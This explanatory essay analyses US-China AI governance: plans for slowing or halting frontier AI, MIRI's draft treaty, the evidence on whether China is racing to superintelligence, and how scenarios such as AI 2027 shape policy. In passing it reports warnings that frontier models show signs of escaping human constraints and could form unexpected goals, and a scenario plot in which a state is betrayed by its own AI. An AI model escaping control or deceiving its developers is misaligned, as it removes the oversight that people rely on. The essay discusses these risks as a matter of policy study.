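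AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to regulate American companies first, as Kokotajlo has also suggested. A domestic law would not need China's consent, and it would give the US government some practice at inspecting AI companies before it had to inspect China's.

### Stopping instead of slowing

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips, limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The treaty is close to Plan S, and Lifland cites it as an example.

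The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. This second limit would help enforce the first, because 16 H100s running at typical efficiency would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

A halt makes some kinds of cheating easier to spot. Under the treaty, an undeclared cluster of even a few dozen chips is a violation, whereas under Plan A large data centres are normal and another would be easy to hide in a fast-growing economy. The treaty's ban on research would also deprive a covert project of the new methods that would be published under Plan A, and the project would have much further to go if the halt began soon.

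But a halt gives a cheat more time. Under Plan A, the legal projects keep improving, so a slow covert project may never overtake them. Under a halt, the legal projects stop improving, and a covert project that would take 34 years could eventually win if nobody found it. A stockpile of 100,000 hidden chips might hardly matter under Plan A but be very valuable in a world that had closed its chip factories. Inspections would therefore have to work for as long as the treaty lasted.

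MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections and opening some routes to authoritarian control. It doesn't expect governments to sign the treaty soon, and proposes building up to it in stages.

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends mainly on whether people can learn to align superintelligence by building slightly better systems and studying them. If they can, Plan A lets them learn as they go. If some small step might produce an uncontrollable system, an early halt is safer, because nobody can be sure which step that is.

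| Plan | What the United States does | What China does | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens its research and slows down under a deal | Signs the deal and accepts inspections | Companies in many countries catch up |
| B | Slows China by force while it works on safety | Refuses a deal | Sabotage makes it last longer |
| C | Slows down alone | Keeps working | Safety work uses it up, and its length limits the pause |
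| D | Makes no serious effort to slow down | Keeps working | Little of it goes to safety |
| S | Halts development | Halts as well | It stops mattering while the halt holds |

A scenario can move from one plan to another. Lifland prefers a pause, then an attempt at Plan A or S, then Plan B. Starting with Plan C would leave time to seek a deal, but the lead would shrink during the talks, so a later move to Plan B would need more sabotage.

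### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to none of this. They had the incident channel from September and the undefined "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after the November meeting. Bessent had described a commitment to human control of major military operations, but it was still not in writing. A written commitment would extend the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

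Amodei has described a range of possible agreements, which Kumari lists from narrow to broad. Governments could ban certain dangerous uses, test models for acute risks, set up a world standards body or limit how fast AI improves itself. A broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Amodei thinks any agreement needs either strong verification or terms so modest that cheating would bring no decisive military gain.

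An incident channel easily meets the second condition, since neither country gives anything up by using it. A written promise about military operations would be a ban on a dangerous use, the narrowest kind of agreement on the list. Plan A is broader than any agreement on the list.

Support for going further comes mostly from inside the industry. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed it.

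A scenario that starts from late 2026 can therefore include the incident channel in its baseline, but any much stronger agreement needs an event to explain it. The obvious candidate is a serious accident that frightens both governments. Even then, they could not inspect each other's data centres without methods that protect military and commercial secrets. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on such methods now. In a branch with a deal in 2029, that work would have to be well under way before the accident.

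## Checking the assumption that China is racing

Whether a deal or a threat would work depends partly on what Beijing wants. A government determined to build superintelligence first might sign a treaty only to slow the United States down, while one that mainly wants better factories could sign and lose little. Scenarios often merge three claims: Chinese companies want very capable AI, the Chinese state wants to lead in AI, and the state is racing to superintelligence. There is good evidence for the first two but so far not much for the third.

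### What Chinese companies want

Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai (also called Zhipu), told employees in July that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). One of his four technical priorities was "fully self-training". In November he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (2026).

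Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, writes that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told officials and investors in March to expect "self-evolution" to dominate the field for the coming year. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in AGI.

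Other developers do similar work. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers both to be attempts at recursive self-improvement, although neither developer used the term.

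By AGI, these companies usually mean something more modest than superintelligence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts from July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The blogger jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That distinction may not protect anyone, because a company that automates its own research to reach human-level AI could get something much more capable than it wanted.

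### What the Chinese state wants

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) goes further, describing Xi as funding programmes to dominate the technologies of the future. The USCC is the congressional commission that recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Chinese writers also use the language of competition. Zhou (2026) writes in a September commentary, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, that the contest over models keeps escalating and the gap with America is narrowing.

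A country can lead in AI in several ways. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and that AGI was not their goal. He described China as running "several different AI races", for cheaper models, wider adoption and machines that act in the physical world.

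The spending figures in Chan's testimony fit this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, an average of more than $160 billion each. But Chinese companies have less capital and fewer chips, so low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Chan attributes China's choices to both these constraints and Beijing's priorities. Insofar as the constraints are responsible, China might change its aims once it has more chips.

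Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Shanghai accounts, thinks Beijing has chosen to pursue leadership through openness and has thereby implicitly rejected the idea that a few months' lead is decisive. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering limits on exports of China's most advanced models, which suggests that they see those models as strategic assets. However, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. They may not have known about the plan, or it may have been narrower than the reports implied.

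### Whether the state is racing to superintelligence

The best textual evidence for a race is China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, which calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In 2017 the Chinese term translated here as AGI could mean general-purpose AI, but Qian points out that the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. Zheng Nanning, an AGI researcher, also briefed the Politburo in April 2025, at a session chaired by Xi.

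Exploring AGI is much less than racing to build it. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is for making chips, not AGI. China has also not merged its AI companies, although *AI 2027* expected it to have done so by now.

Xi's remarks show some awareness of the danger. After warning of a "loss of control" in June, he said in July that countries must keep AI "always under human control", according to CBS News. Paul Triolo and Graylin, who both attended the Shanghai conference, formed different impressions of how far the concern has spread. Triolo considered Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as control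 over information, and he found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Both may be right if Xi is more concerned about loss of control than the officials and companies below him.

Fear of losing control of AI does not rule out racing to build it. American companies warn about losing control while building stronger models. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September China's foreign ministry also called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said that Beijing gives equal weight to development and security.

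Each claim leads to a different China in a scenario:

| Assumption | Chinese AI projects | Beijing when takeoff starts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the companies are ambitious | Stay separate and compete for customers | May notice late, but can order a halt without giving up a national goal |
| The state also wants to lead in AI | Get subsidies and Chinese chips but stay mostly separate | Resists limits that would keep it in second place |
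| The state is racing to superintelligence | Merge and work in secret at guarded sites | Steals models, threatens attacks or demands a deal |

*AI 2027* uses the last row. The second row fits the evidence from 2026 better.

### How much one official essay can show

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

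The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The essay calls for red lines and human control, but also for room for industry to experiment, and it does not call for a slowdown. It blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls. It suggests that governments build trust by working first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though this would do little to contain an AI with its own goals.

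An April editorial in the same journal, *Qiushi*, could support a very different scenario. In it, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the great-power technology contest among six kinds of threat to China, according to Trivium China (2026). A writer who read only this editorial would picture a government preparing for a struggle, rather than the government afraid of extinction that the November essay alone would suggest.

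An article in *Qiushi* shows what Party editors are willing to publish, but it does not amount to a decision by the leadership. jacquesthibs notes that some people may read the November essay as the journal's own view. The warning was probably intentional, though, because the journal's website republished part of the essay on 27 November as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), keeping the warning and leaving out the complaint about export controls.

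To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might start by thinking there is a 30% chance that China's leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. If an essay like this is twice as likely to appear when they do as when they don't, the reader should raise that estimate to 46%. The estimate shouldn't rise much further, because a government that only wanted to slow the Americans down might publish the same essay. An act that put China at a competitive disadvantage would be better evidence. If Beijing held back one of its best models for fear of losing control, and a government with that fear was eight times as likely to do so as one without it, the estimate should rise from 30% to 77%.

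### The race as a story told in the West

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, and three co-authors argue that American companies have promoted the idea of a race with China to get the policies they want. One of the four summarises the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On this account, the idea may rest on basic misconceptions about China's aims for AI, and companies and officials who repeat it distort the debate about AI rules in both countries and make cooperation harder.

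US technology companies have cited competition with China in their lobbying since at least 2018. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called the practice an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they asked for more defence spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive at the time, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund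 shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

This shows that the story was useful to the people telling it, but not that it is false. Companies would cite a real threat too, and some of them surely believed in this one. The article also doesn't prove that lobbying, rather than the Pentagon's own concerns, produced the larger budgets. It is more revealing that people used the same threat to argue for opposite policies. Zuckerberg used it to argue against regulation, while in 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, used it to argue for more public spending and tighter export controls. People have little reason to check what China is doing if they can win an argument just by mentioning it.

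Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism applies best to the third claim. The Chinese government did publish a plan to lead in AI, and commentators such as Zhou describe a race independently of Silicon Valley. But the race Zhou describes is over benchmark scores, prices, open models and electricity, and that kind of race can go on for decades without a winner.

### Whether capability matters more than aims

Defenders of the race assumption could reply that a government can change its aims in a week. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem very convinced about AGI. He worried about China becoming convinced late, because latecomers pay more to catch up. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) assesses existing Chinese systems and calls them a serious and growing threat to American security.

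Qian also points out that Western analysts look for words like "AGI" in Chinese policy documents, but Chinese researchers often have no reason to use them. MiniMax can automate its programming to save money and end up with much the same system as a company that set out to automate AI research. Analysts should therefore track what Chinese systems can do.

China's capabilities are a good guide to how far behind it is, but not to whether Beijing would merge its companies, attack a data centre or sign a treaty, because those are choices. If Beijing decided to race in early 2027, it could probably pool its researchers and chips within months. Its effort would then be better organised, but that wouldn't end its shortage of chips or put it in the lead.

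If China decided to race, it might also take a different route. Many Chinese scientists think human-level AI will need robots that learn from the physical world, and Qian expects this kind of self-improvement to be much slower than the software self-improvement American companies have in mind. Beijing might then invest heavily in robots while an American company automated its own research. That could leave China further behind in a short takeoff, but its factories would be an advantage in a long one. Scenario writers can also vary their assumptions about when Beijing starts to race and what kind of AI it races towards.

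### How a scenario could help cause the race

Suppose American officials read a convincing story in which China merges its AI projects and races for superintelligence. They conclude that this is already happening, so they restrict more chips and tell American companies to hurry. Beijing sees an attempt to hold China down and starts to race, which American officials take as proof that the story was right.

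In a trust dilemma, a loss of confidence on one side might be enough to start a race. In one of the earlier examples, a country should pause only if it is at least 62% confident that its rival will pause too. If a scenario lowered Washington's confidence from 70% to 50%, Washington would race, even though nothing had changed in Beijing. Beijing would then do best to race as well.

Export controls are the nearest real example. According to Transformer, the Biden administration imposed them partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Chan says that these controls, together with earlier ones from Trump's first term, shocked the Chinese system and greatly sped up its chip programme. Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of that market before 2023. China had long wanted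 its own chip industry and had set ambitious targets in 2014, so the controls accelerated an existing effort, and the race they set off was for chips rather than superintelligence.

American talk of a race also affects how Beijing interprets American warnings. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses leading American companies of using AI risks to keep competitors out and says that some in Washington exaggerate a "China AI threat" to justify chip controls. A Chinese official who believes this will probably suspect a trick when Americans propose a joint slowdown.

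Nobody has shown that *AI 2027* changed a policy. Its "race" ending is a warning, but readers can accept the race and ignore the warning. Senator Ted Cruz said in September that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to CBS News. A scenario is less likely to encourage this kind of thinking if it clearly presents China's racing as an assumption and includes a branch in which China isn't racing.

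### How Chinese media received AI 2027

A scenario could also convince Chinese readers that they are in a race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* gives some idea of what those readers saw. The researchers searched Chinese news outlets, video sites, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to find more. They analysed nine items, mostly from 4–7 April 2025, the first days after AI 2027 came out.

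Going by the study's descriptions, four of the nine accounts left out China, the fictional company DeepCent and the race. One, an article on the mainstream platforms Sina Finance and The Paper, had a timeline that included Agent-2 and Agent-4 but nothing about China. Another was a subtitled podcast interview that stopped before the part called "Race with China". The fullest versions appeared in less prominent places. One blogger covered the theft of the model and China's betrayal by its own AI, but called China "East Big". Another version presented the whole story as science fiction and had 24 views after two weeks.

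The main exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, with about 155,000 views. Users openly debated the rivalry and the chip controls, and many complained that the scenario was biased against China. Some Chinese readers therefore saw a story about dangerous AI that left out the race, while others read about the race and thought it was hostile propaganda, so neither group was given much reason to want a joint slowdown.

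The researchers think self-censorship probably caused the omissions, though they can't tell whether writers, editors or officials made the cuts. The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China, even though its plot includes the fall of the Communist Party. The researchers suggest that if Beijing came to see AGI as a security priority, it might block such forecasts more consistently and issue its own official line. The lack of blocking in 2025 is only weak evidence that Beijing did not yet see AGI that way, because few people were reading most of these posts and censors had little reason to block them. We also can't infer what Chinese officials thought from nine items, since officials could read the original in English.

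### Four questions about a scenario's China

- Are its motives sourced? A good scenario points to plans, budgets or decisions, with dates, and explains any later change of mind. Speeches alone are not enough, because in the same year the Chinese government has warned of losing control of AI and rejected calls to slow down.
- Does it see the same warning signs? Chinese companies use similar training methods and sometimes learn from American models, so misaligned behaviour should also turn up in Chinese tests. If only American researchers notice it, the scenario needs to say why.
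- Can it move first? Beijing could propose a deal or restrict its own models without waiting for Washington. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines it licensing the strongest Chinese models according to their hacking skills, or sharing them with ministries and large companies before release.
- Would the plot survive swapping the two countries? It may fail for a good reason, such as America's larger stock of chips. But if the swapped version seems wrong only because Americans are now stealing the model, the original relied on a stereotype.
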